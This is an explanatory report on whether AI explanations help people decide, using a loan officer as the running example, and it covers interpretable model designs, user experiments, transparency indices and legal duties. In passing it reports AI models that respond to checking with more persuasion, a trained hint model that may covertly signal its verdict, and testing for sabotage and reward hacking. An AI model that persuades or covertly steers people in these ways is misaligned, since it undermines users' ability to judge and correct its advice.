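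Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing than ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to use. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took about a day of work. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones, but hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the surviving weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But a circuit for "decline" would need to cover much more than quotation marks, and Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large.

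They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's activations for the kind of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. If this can be made to work on harder tasks, a bank might use a sparse model to study one narrow behaviour of its existing model.

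### A language model with concepts built in

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with about 8 billion weights and called it the first inherently interpretable one. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), reports that the model's average score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used roughly 2 to 16 times more computing.

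To get the concepts, the company had another language model tag 44 million passages of text. Software grouped the tags into more than 33,000 named concepts, and a smaller model then labelled the training text with them. Steerling learned to predict these labels as well as the text. Just before the output, it builds its activations as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the part from named concepts, u is the part from unnamed concepts that the model found during training, and ε is the remainder. Each possible token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts and the remainder. After the last training stage the report describes, each token uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

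In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The named concepts that contributed most to a passage of the answer were "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Retail Speculative Trading". "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address" came next and seem to concern the wording more than the advice. If the officer saw "Risk and Danger" beside "decline", she still wouldn't know what was risky about the café. The layers that determine which concepts apply are as hard to read as those of any other model, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

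The report attributes about 88% of the output to concepts and about 12% to the remainder. The 88% includes unnamed concepts, so the share that a person can read may be much lower. The company also showed people lists of words typical of 100 concepts. In 55% of their responses they recognised a clear concept, and in 17% they found the list incoherent. On a smaller sample, they rated the machine-written names slightly above names written by other people. This is reassuring about the names, but it doesn't show that the model uses each concept only for what its name describes.

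Across seven tests, Steerling averaged 51.6%, while the six open models in the comparison averaged about 58% and the best of them 67.3%. The other models used more computing, so the gap can't be attributed to readability alone. The company's controlled experiments, in which it trained models with and without the concepts, are better evidence. They suggest that including the concepts lowers performance slightly, and that the loss doesn't grow with the size of the model. All these results come from the company that sells Steerling.

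Users can also turn a concept up or down, as Plant and Guo (2026) show in *Introducing Clarity* using the company's chat service. When they asked for a description of a computer scientist, the result was very male. After they suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral. They conclude that people can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. One neutral description is weak evidence for that, since the hiring study described earlier found bias in models' choices but not in their written reasoning.

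### Let the model read and a rule decide

The bank could also keep an ordinary language model and give it a smaller job. The model reads the café's file and fills in a short form with the monthly income, the debts and any missed payments, and gives a page number for each entry. A scoring rule then makes the recommendation. Suppose every applicant starts with 250 points, gains 30 for a steady income and loses 40 for each missed payment, and the bank declines anybody under 200. The model finds a steady income and three missed payments, so the score is

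250 + 30 − 3 × 40 = 160

and the rule gives "decline".

The officer can follow this completely. She opens the page with the missed payments and sees that all three date from the month when the bank's software wrongly recorded them. She removes them, and the score becomes 280, which means "approve". If the missed payments had been real, she could have told the café owner truthfully what decided the case.

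The officer can now see what the recommendation is based on, but it is still unclear how the model arrived at "three missed payments" from the file. That is much easier for her to deal with, because she can check a missed payment against a bank statement in a minute, while nothing in the file can confirm "decline".

Omissions are harder to catch. If the model omits a fourth missed payment on page 47, the form looks just as complete, and she would have to read the whole file to find out. A short form is at least less likely to contain an error. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a form with eight entries contains an error about 8% of the time, compared with 73% for 130 entries.

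Some entries that look like facts require judgment. If the model has to enter whether the owner's plan is realistic, it is making much of the decision again. Even for "steady income", the model might be more likely to count an uneven income as steady in some postcodes than in others. The bank could define "steady" as no month below $5,000, then swap the postcodes in old files and see whether the entries change.

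A language model could also draft the scoring rule. It wouldn't matter much how the model came up with it, since analysts can read a rule of a few lines, test it on past loans and change it. They would still have to decide what counts as a good rule. If they chose the rule that best matched past officers' decisions, it would repeat those officers' mistakes.

The rule also leaves out anything not covered by the form, such as a hospital about to open across the street. The officer can see that the hospital is missing and take it into account herself. We would need to test whether the rule is as accurate as a language model that uses the whole file. Rudin's results make it plausible, but they concern simple models in general, not rules applied to forms that a language model has filled in.

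### After further training

Steerling's sum stays exact however much further training changes the weights, because it is only arithmetic, but the names could become inaccurate. If the bank fine-tuned the model only on past recommendations, nothing in the training would prevent "missed payments" from gradually taking on other information that helped to predict those recommendations.

A language model can become less readable during training even when its developer is training for readability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the overlap between named and unnamed concepts stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the final third. The company changed the training method and continued for another 150 billion tokens, which reduced its measure of overlap from 1.91 to 1.55.

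Guide Labs' chat service uses a version of Steerling trained further to follow instructions. Plant and Guo show concepts from that version but don't measure how readable it is. The June 2026 edition of the technical report measures readability before and after training on the extra 150 billion tokens, but it has no section on fine-tuning and mentions training with rewards only as a future prospect. Outsiders can't easily measure how instruction training affects readability, because Guide Labs released the original model without its training code.

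The weight-sparse experiments concern pretrained models. Ordinary fine-tuning would probably turn many of the zeros back into small weights unless the developer kept enforcing the limit, and researchers would have to trace the circuits again either way. A developer can avoid this problem until the next update by adding the MIT bottleneck after all other training. LLNL, an American national laboratory, describes a concept bottleneck for language models that is also added last. None of these experiments shows that a readable design stays readable through preference training or reinforcement learning.

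A separate scoring rule doesn't change when a vendor retrains the language model, but the model may start to read files differently. The bank could keep 200 old files for which its staff have recorded the correct entries, and test each new version on them before officers use it. If the share of wrong entries rose from 1% to 4%, the bank would know the new version was worse at this job without understanding why.

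## Do people decide better when they are given explanations?

The bank could find out whether explanations help by comparing officers who get the advice and explanations with officers who get only the advice. Many experiments instead compare people who have a model with people who have none, so any benefit they find could come from the advice alone.

For a picture of the evidence before current models, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. They put every result on one scale, Hedges' g, which is roughly

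g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / (typical spread of scores)

If accuracy typically varied by ten percentage points between officers, a g of 0.5 would be a difference of five points.

People with help from AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an effect size of 0.23. Combinations did well when the person was better than the AI and badly when the AI was better, so an officer whose model is more accurate than she is would be in the less promising situation. A later summary by the same researchers lists human ability, AI ability and the type of task as the factors that mattered, and does not include explanations.

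In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find the experiments and extract the numbers, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The uncertainty ranges for this figure and the earlier one overlap, so the shortfall hasn't clearly grown, but newer models haven't removed it.

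This time explanations seemed to matter, since people improved more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave one (p = 0.002). The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as using better models. Even if explanations did cause the larger improvement, they could have done so just by persuading people to follow the model in cases where it was more accurate than they were.

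### The same advice, with and without an explanation

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, made the comparison the bank needs. They recruited 320 people online and showed each of them 20 short tables, each describing a person. Half the participants judged whether a student would pass a class, and half judged whether the person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the predictions. The rest also saw explanations, which the researchers had told GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

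Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). If explanations had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance 44% of the time. The groups did differ in how often they followed the prediction (p = 0.03), and the neutral explanations had the clearest effect. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive used exaggerated language and raised reliance less, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

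An unplanned analysis suggests why accuracy stayed the same. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation scored higher than the model, compared with 23% of those who saw a persuasive explanation, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

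With 80 people for each kind of explanation, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Explanations also had little opportunity to help, since the participants knew nothing about the student beyond the table the model used. A loan officer who has visited the café knows things that weren't in the model's input, and an explanation might help her see whether the model accounted for them.

Older experiments with simpler models mostly had similar results. In the lending task of *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, members of the public accepted 62.0% of a model's wrong recommendations when they got no explanation and 62.5% when they got one based on the applicant's features. They accepted 70.9% when the explanation was the outcome the model predicted.

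Explanations may improve people's understanding of a model without changing what they decide. Marusich and colleagues describe an experiment by Martens and colleagues (2025), who had a language model turn SHAP scores for another model's decisions into short stories. People who read the stories understood that other model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw scores, but both groups agreed with its decisions about as often.

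### When half the answers are wrong

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the kinds of explanation that chatbots now show. They gave high school graduates hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from DeepSeek-R1. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

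One group of 25 people saw only the model's answer. Four other groups of 25 saw the answer along with either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

The paper reports each group's accuracy and its recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. With half the answers wrong, the accuracy formula given earlier becomes

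accuracy = ½ · (right answers accepted) + ½ · (wrong answers rejected)

so the share of wrong answers that people rejected is twice the accuracy minus the recall. For the group that saw only answers, this gives 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7%.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% |
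| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Arguments on both sides were the only explanations that clearly raised the share of wrong answers people rejected, which is the experiment's best result on over-reliance.

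People who saw reasoning traces were as accurate as people who saw arguments on both sides. Compared with people who saw only the answer, they accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. The paper's summary of traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative" understates these results for traces. In another of the paper's tables, calculated slightly differently, people with traces rejected 46.0% of wrong answers, against 45.8% for people who saw only the answer, so the small increase in accepted wrong answers in the table above may not be real.

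Palod and colleagues' main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They report that traces and one-sided explanations increased it, but in their own figures it was highest in the group given no explanation, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups. They attribute the high figure to those participants' limited knowledge, but they recruited every group in the same way.

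These differences are also uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone would typically move the gap between two groups by about seven percentage points, which is more than the gap between 46.7% and 53.1%. The paper's main text reports no significance tests.

The ranking would change if the model were right more often. If people kept the same habits with a model that was right 90% of the time, those with arguments on both sides would be right in 66% of cases and those with reasoning traces in 73%, because accepting right answers would matter far more than catching wrong ones. Anyone who accepted every answer would be right in 90% of cases. People would probably accept more answers if they knew the model was that good, but the example shows that the best type of explanation can depend on how often the model is right.

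People's ratings were a poor guide to how much an explanation helped them judge answers. They said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the traces, although the arguments came from a model that had no part in producing the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A muddled trace may therefore be a useful warning, at least when half the answers are wrong.

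### Something to check

Explanations seem to help more when they give people something to check. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked people general knowledge questions and showed them a language model's answers. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether they were right or wrong. Links to sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones.

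People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, for example when it contradicted itself. The loan officer can check for this without extra software. But a consistent explanation can still be wrong, and post-training may make explanations more polished without making them more accurate. Kim and colleagues caution that sources presumably won't help if they are junk or the links don't work. Pages that are relevant but don't support the claim, which turned up often in the tests of cited reports, probably won't help either.

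*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that explanations could reduce over-reliance in a maze task. The explanations highlighted a path on the maze itself, so people could trace it. This supports Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they make an answer easy to verify.

The maze experiments also show that over-reliance depends partly on how much effort people put into checking. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for a correctly completed maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. Low-paid participants in an online experiment may therefore rely on a model more than a loan officer would if her job depended on the decision. But she also has a queue of applications, and the time it takes to check each one could make her rely on the model more.

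### Training explanations on people's decisions

If people's approval is the wrong target for training explanations, a developer could instead reward explanations that lead to correct decisions. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, using the task of telling whether a person or an AI wrote a social media post.

They first collected 21,263 judgments from volunteers, who saw each post with a few hints such as "look for informal emotive language". The hints came from leading language models and never stated a verdict. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers then trained a small network to predict, from a post and its hints, how people would judge it. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make another language model, Qwen 3.6, write better hints. Apart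 from penalties for length and for straying too far from the original model, and a lower limit of −5, the reward was

reward = 1 + log q

where q is the predicted probability that a person who reads the hints will judge the post correctly. Hints that leave people guessing (q = 0.5) earn about 0.31. Hints that mislead nine people in ten (q = 0.1) earn about −1.30, so misleading people costs far more than failing to help them.

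In a randomised test with 693 new participants and 7,455 judgments, people given these hints were right an estimated 63.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the best alternative. That alternative used the same method but learned from a language model's imitation of human judgments, so real people's decisions evidently contained something the imitation lacked. People given hints trained on another model's preferences were right 51.0% of the time, which again suggests that explanations a judge prefers can be useless for making decisions.

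The test had no group without hints, so it doesn't show how much the hints helped. It also doesn't show what people learned from them. A hint about "informal emotive language" suggests a human writer, and one about neatly balanced contrasts suggests a machine. Training rewarded any wording that led people to the right answer, so the model may have learned to signal its own verdict through its choice of words. People would then be following disguised advice. They might have scored higher if the advice had been given openly, since a language model acting as a participant was right 76.4% of the time.

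One way to find out would be to compare how often people make mistakes when the model's hints point to the wrong answer. A bank would also struggle to use this training because it requires the correct answer for every case, including applicants the bank turned away.

### When the participants are professionals

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing a task that wasn't their job. This may matter, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gained less from AI than other participants did. A professional might get more out of an explanation because she can compare it with years of similar cases. She might also accept it more readily because it is written in the language of her profession.

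In an experiment closer to the loan officer's work, 228 experienced evaluators decided which innovation proposals should advance, and researchers compared their decisions with those of four experts. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reported the experiment in the trade press. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* appears to describe the same experiment, by researchers affiliated with Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington. The evaluators' decisions were closer to the experts' when an AI recommended passing or rejecting a proposal without giving an explanation. Adding an explanation written by a language model removed that improvement.

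The difference was largest when the model recommended rejection. With an explanation, the evaluators let through fewer proposals that the experts would have stopped, but they also rejected substantially more that the experts would have advanced. At the bank, nobody would notice these mistaken rejections.

The experiment is the most relevant evidence here for the loan officer, since it compares advice with and without an explanation and uses experienced people. But it measures agreement with four experts, who can misjudge which ideas will succeed, so an evaluator who disagreed with them after reading an explanation may sometimes have made the better decision. Both reports of the experiment are also secondhand.

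Research on real small-business lending suggests what an explanation would need to add. In *The Value of Man in AI Man*, loan officers worked with AI recommendations. They contributed more when they collected and used soft information, which is hard to put in a form, such as an impression of how an owner runs her kitchen. They contributed less when they distrusted algorithms, were mentally tired, or had interests that differed from the lender's.

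Evaluating loan officers on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved also made soft information more valuable and reduced the harm from conflicting interests, but it worsened the effects of distrust and fatigue. This field evidence doesn't test explanations, but it suggests that an explanation won't help much if it only repeats what is in the loan file to an officer who is too tired to use what she knows.

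### People who would rather not know

Explanations can only help people who open them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers for a private American lender and decide on real $10,000 loans. Chan recruited 2,512 participants online, according to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*. They saw pairs of unemployed applicants. An AI rated one applicant in each pair as having less than a 10% chance of default and the other as having more than a 90% chance. Participants could follow the AI's recommendation and fund only the safer applicant, or override it and fund both.

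When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised applicants for being female or not white, participants were more likely to override it. Whether this improved their decisions depends on the goal. Following the AI was more profitable for the lender, so many of these overrides would count as mistakes if judged only by repayment, but a bank that also wants to treat applicants fairly might consider them successes.

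Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants looked at the AI's risk predictions, but only about 45% looked at an explanation when they had the choice. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the prediction than those whose pay didn't, but less willing to see the explanation. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, they were about ten percentage points more likely than the other group to skip the explanation.

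The gap almost disappeared when the explanations contained no demographic information, so these participants weren't simply trying to save reading time. Chan interprets their behaviour as willful ignorance. As long as they didn't know that the AI penalised women, they could follow its advice and earn the bonus without feeling responsible.

A second experiment removed the moral conflict and revealed a different problem. Participants saw an applicant whom an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year employment gap. They said how much they would pay for an explanation showing whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the applicant had spent the gap earning a professional certificate.

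This should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap caused the label, participants now knew that the AI had misread the gap and that they should probably disregard the label. If something else caused the label, knowing about the certificate gave them no reason to disregard it. But they were willing to pay 25.6% less for the explanation. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through this reasoning.

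The same applies to the loan officer who remembers that a software fault created false missed payments in March. She can use that knowledge to decide whether to trust the model only if she also learns whether the model used those payments. Chan's evidence suggests that she may not ask for the explanation because she feels she already knows enough. A bank could display the explanation automatically instead of hiding it behind a button, and train officers with examples like this one.

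Chan's participants were not professional loan officers, and real applicants rarely fall neatly into two groups with a 10% and a 90% chance of default. A professional who has to sign the decision letter might be more curious about the reasons, but she might also have stronger motives to avoid learning them, since her salary or promotion could depend on the loans she approves.

### Deciding first, and other remedies

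Asking an officer to record her own decision before she sees the model's is an example of cognitive forcing, the use of features that make people think before they can accept advice. Zana Buçinca and two colleagues reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. According to Shu and colleagues, the design that helped people most was also the one they rated least favourably. A bank that chose its software based on which version officers liked would probably reject this design.

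Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same work as finding that people who are less inclined to think hard are more likely to over-rely on AI. The officers who most need such a feature may therefore also dislike it most.

Reducing over-reliance doesn't guarantee better decisions, because people can rely less on advice by rejecting more of it, good and bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested several remedies for over-reliance on logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test. Later papers summarise the results differently, though the gains were modest on either account. Palod and colleagues say that the remedies reduced over-reliance but failed to improve appropriate reliance. Marusich and colleagues say that a permanent disclaimer tended to improve appropriate reliance, while other remedies reduced over-reliance but made people slower.

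Deciding first has another advantage for the bank, which would get the record of initial judgments that it needs to measure appropriate reliance.

Showing people how uncertain a model is has also had mixed results. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment, published in 2024 by some of the same researchers, in which people made better decisions when they saw information about the model's uncertainty than when they saw only its prediction. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust sensibly but did not make their decisions more accurate. Both experiments used conventional models. A language model that has become overconfident in post-training would show high confidence, such as 95%, for too many of its wrong answers, so showing its confidence could be worse than showing none.

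Showing people arguments on both sides looks promising when they are unsure. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who thought they might solve a problem with more time judged 64% of answers correctly with arguments on both sides and 47% with the answer alone. People who said they knew the answer immediately did worse with the arguments, judging 62% correctly compared with 80% with the answer alone. These are subgroups of a small sample, but a well-written argument for the wrong side could plausibly lead an expert to abandon a correct judgment.

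Asking the model more questions isn't a safe substitute. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes research in which a model responded with more persuasion when professionals tried to validate its output. An officer who asks "are you sure about the café?" may get a better argument for "decline" but no new evidence.

Using explanations takes time, and experiments often undercount it. Marusich and colleagues found that people took much longer to decide after reading an extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers started timing only after the whole explanation had appeared, word by word, so the measured times left out most of the reading.

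If an officer spends twenty minutes on each file, she can handle about 22 applications in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Spending three more minutes recording her own view and another three reading arguments on both sides would reduce that to about 17. The bank could save some of this time by showing the arguments only when her initial decision differs from the model's. She would then read them only in cases where the advice could change the outcome, but this approach would miss any mistake that she and the model both made.

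Explanations may also matter less than how the bank divides the work. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, even compared with the better of the two working alone (p = 0.031). This finding is also exploratory, but it fits the arrangement in which the model fills in a form about the café and the officer checks the entries against the file.

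### From a twenty-minute task to a job

An experiment that lasts twenty minutes can't measure how a person's attention to explanations changes over a year. An online participant who sees eight answers, four of them wrong, has good reason to stay alert. A loan officer whose model is right 90% of the time may see a dozen good recommendations in a row before a bad one, and she may stop reading the explanations long before then.

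Experiments also give people feedback they don't get on the job. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, so they could learn when to distrust the model. A loan officer may not find out for years, or ever, whether a decision was right.

Most of these tasks force people to choose one of two answers, whereas an officer who isn't sure can phone the owner or ask a colleague. Advice may make her less likely to do so. In the first experiment of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 314 people answered six hard questions about films. Those without access to AI declined to answer 36% of the time. Those who could consult an AI almost never declined, and a repeat of the experiment gave a similar result.

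A further experiment with 812 people compared confidence with and without extra money for accuracy. Without AI, average confidence was about 30 without the extra money and 38 with it. With AI available, it was 76 even without the extra money. An officer using a model may therefore feel too sure of her decision to make the phone call that would have settled it.

The effects on skill could take longer still to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who leave their thinking to AI may lose the ability to judge its answers, which would make their reliance less appropriate over time. A first-year officer could do well in every experiment described here because her model is good, and still not learn to assess a café. To detect this, researchers would have to test her without the model after a year of using it.

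The bank could run its own randomised trial, but it would have to be large. If explanations raised accuracy from 88% to 90%, a standard calculation suggests the trial would need about 3,800 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would need more in practice, because decisions by the same officer tend to resemble one another.

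## What do developers disclose, and what must users be told?

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a new model. It describes the model, the tests they ran before release and the risks they found. The loan officer might read one to find out how often the model makes mistakes on loan files and what its post-training rewarded.

Anthropic (2026) published the system card for its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February. According to the abstract, the model is strong at software engineering and at knowledge work such as financial analysis. Anthropic tested the model's safeguards, honesty and effect on users' wellbeing. A broad "alignment assessment" covered sabotage, whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended). The company also tested for dangerous capabilities, as its own safety policy requires.

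Some of this is useful to a bank, especially the tests of honesty. But no developer could report how often the officer's model is wrong about cafés, because the developer has never seen the bank's files and the bank fine-tuned the model after buying it. Fine-tuning can change error rates a great deal, so even the results on the card may not hold for the officer's version.

Anthropic says in a public summary of a later version, Claude Opus 4.7, that post-training aimed to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in "Claude's constitution", which it has published. The company describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. This tells the bank what the developer was aiming for. To know how suspicious to be of a persuasive case for "decline", the officer would also need to know whether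 the people or programs that rewarded such explanations could check them.

### Scoring the developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

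The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. OpenAI scored 35, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The top three all sell to other businesses, although one company that declined to take part said this type of transparency isn't appropriate for such firms. Their scores may be higher because business customers ask for more information than consumers do, so a bank has some reason to ask.

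The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and the paper concludes that transparency has got worse since then. The comparison is unreliable because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several others stricter. Every company also wrote its own report in 2024, and self-written reports tend to score higher. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore have lost points. Companies that stopped publishing something are better evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

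Companies disclosed the least about their training data, such as its size and the languages and subjects it covers. On average, they satisfied 15% of the indicators in this area, and eight of the 13 companies satisfied none. They also disclosed little about how much people use their models and for what (25%), and about computing power (26%).

The bank might care more about the gaps in testing. Twelve companies publish results from tests of ability, but only two publish the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the test questions. If a model saw a test on lending rules during training, a high score may reflect only memorized answers. Seven companies list the abilities they targeted in post-training. Eight list the measures they took in post-training to reduce risks, but only three publish evidence of how well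 their measures work.

A high score on the index doesn't mean that anyone understands the model. IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model, but nobody could use those facts to work out why the model gave a particular answer. None of the 100 indicators covers whether a person can explain an output. The closest indicator is whether users can see the text a model generates before its answer, but that text may leave out whatever decided the answer.

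### The actual reasons for refusing a loan

Developers choose most of what they disclose, but the law sometimes requires an explanation. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn down an applicant, including a small business such as the café. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of a required score. The regulation's official commentary, as quoted by the trade association CDIA, requires the lender to "disclose the actual reasons for denial" even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness.

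This comes close to a legal requirement for faithful explanations. If the officer followed the model and the postcode decided the case, a letter blaming the café's debts would not comply. Naming the postcode would be accurate but might invite a discrimination claim, since where people live often correlates with race. The bank may not know that the postcode mattered, because both the model's own explanation and a computed attribution can miss it.

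The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that oversees lenders, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing an applicant, even if they use a black-box model that makes those reasons difficult to identify. In a second circular a year later, the CFPB added that a lender can't just tick a reason on a sample form if that reason doesn't accurately explain the refusal.

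The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed its interpretation of the law but not the law itself, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, responded with a paper on the "continued vitality" of 67 withdrawn documents. Lenders now know less about how the agency would treat a language model, but a court could still reach the circulars' conclusion based on the Act alone.

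A bank could comply most easily by using the form and scoring rule described earlier, because the officer could see the actual reasons in the rule.

### A basis that a doctor can review

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must support the professional's judgement without replacing it. And it must let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

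The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria in January 2026 and reissued the new version later that month. The new guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), was still the final version in early September. Unlike the Act, the guidance isn't binding.

FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by stating what the software is for, which patients it covers and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that doctors can judge whether these apply to their patients. With each recommendation, the software should display the relevant facts about the patient and flag anything missing. FDA adds that doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to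 the patient, for example by matching the patient's details to a guideline's criteria.

The maker of a black box could supply most of this, since only the last two items concern an individual patient. A language model could cite a guideline and the patient's test results for the doctor to check, though it has no fixed logic to display. She could then review the medical basis for the recommendation even if the model had arrived at it in some other way. The credit rule requires the true reason for a decision, whereas this criterion is closer to Fok and Weld's view that people need something they can verify.

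FDA doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet the criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), gives the example of software that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA doesn't intend to regulate the software if it predicts a patient's future risk in general, but does if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, even if the inputs are the same.

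*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, criticises FDA for still not clarifying which decisions are time-critical. It also lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, although FDA does mention AI techniques as one of the methods a maker might have to describe.

Software that gives a single recommendation normally fails the third criterion, because FDA regards it as directing the doctor. But under the 2026 guidance, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules for devices if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The doctor's own review matters more in these cases, because she sees no alternatives to compare with the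 recommendation.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. The duties would apply if the café owner applied in her own name, but perhaps not if a company applied. Article 13 requires the provider to make such a system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and, "where applicable", any features that help to explain its output.

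Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware that she may over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article refers to the interpretation tools and methods "available". Together with the phrase "where applicable", this suggests that a provider can comply without a faithful explanation of each recommendation if no method can produce one.

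Article 86 gives the café owner the right to ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The bank might answer that the model recommended "decline", and that an officer reviewed the file and agreed because of the missed payments. If that is true, the answer may well be enough, even though nobody knows why the model recommended "decline".

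*The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a separate chapter of the Act, and it is less clear whether applicants can use it before the high-risk duties apply.

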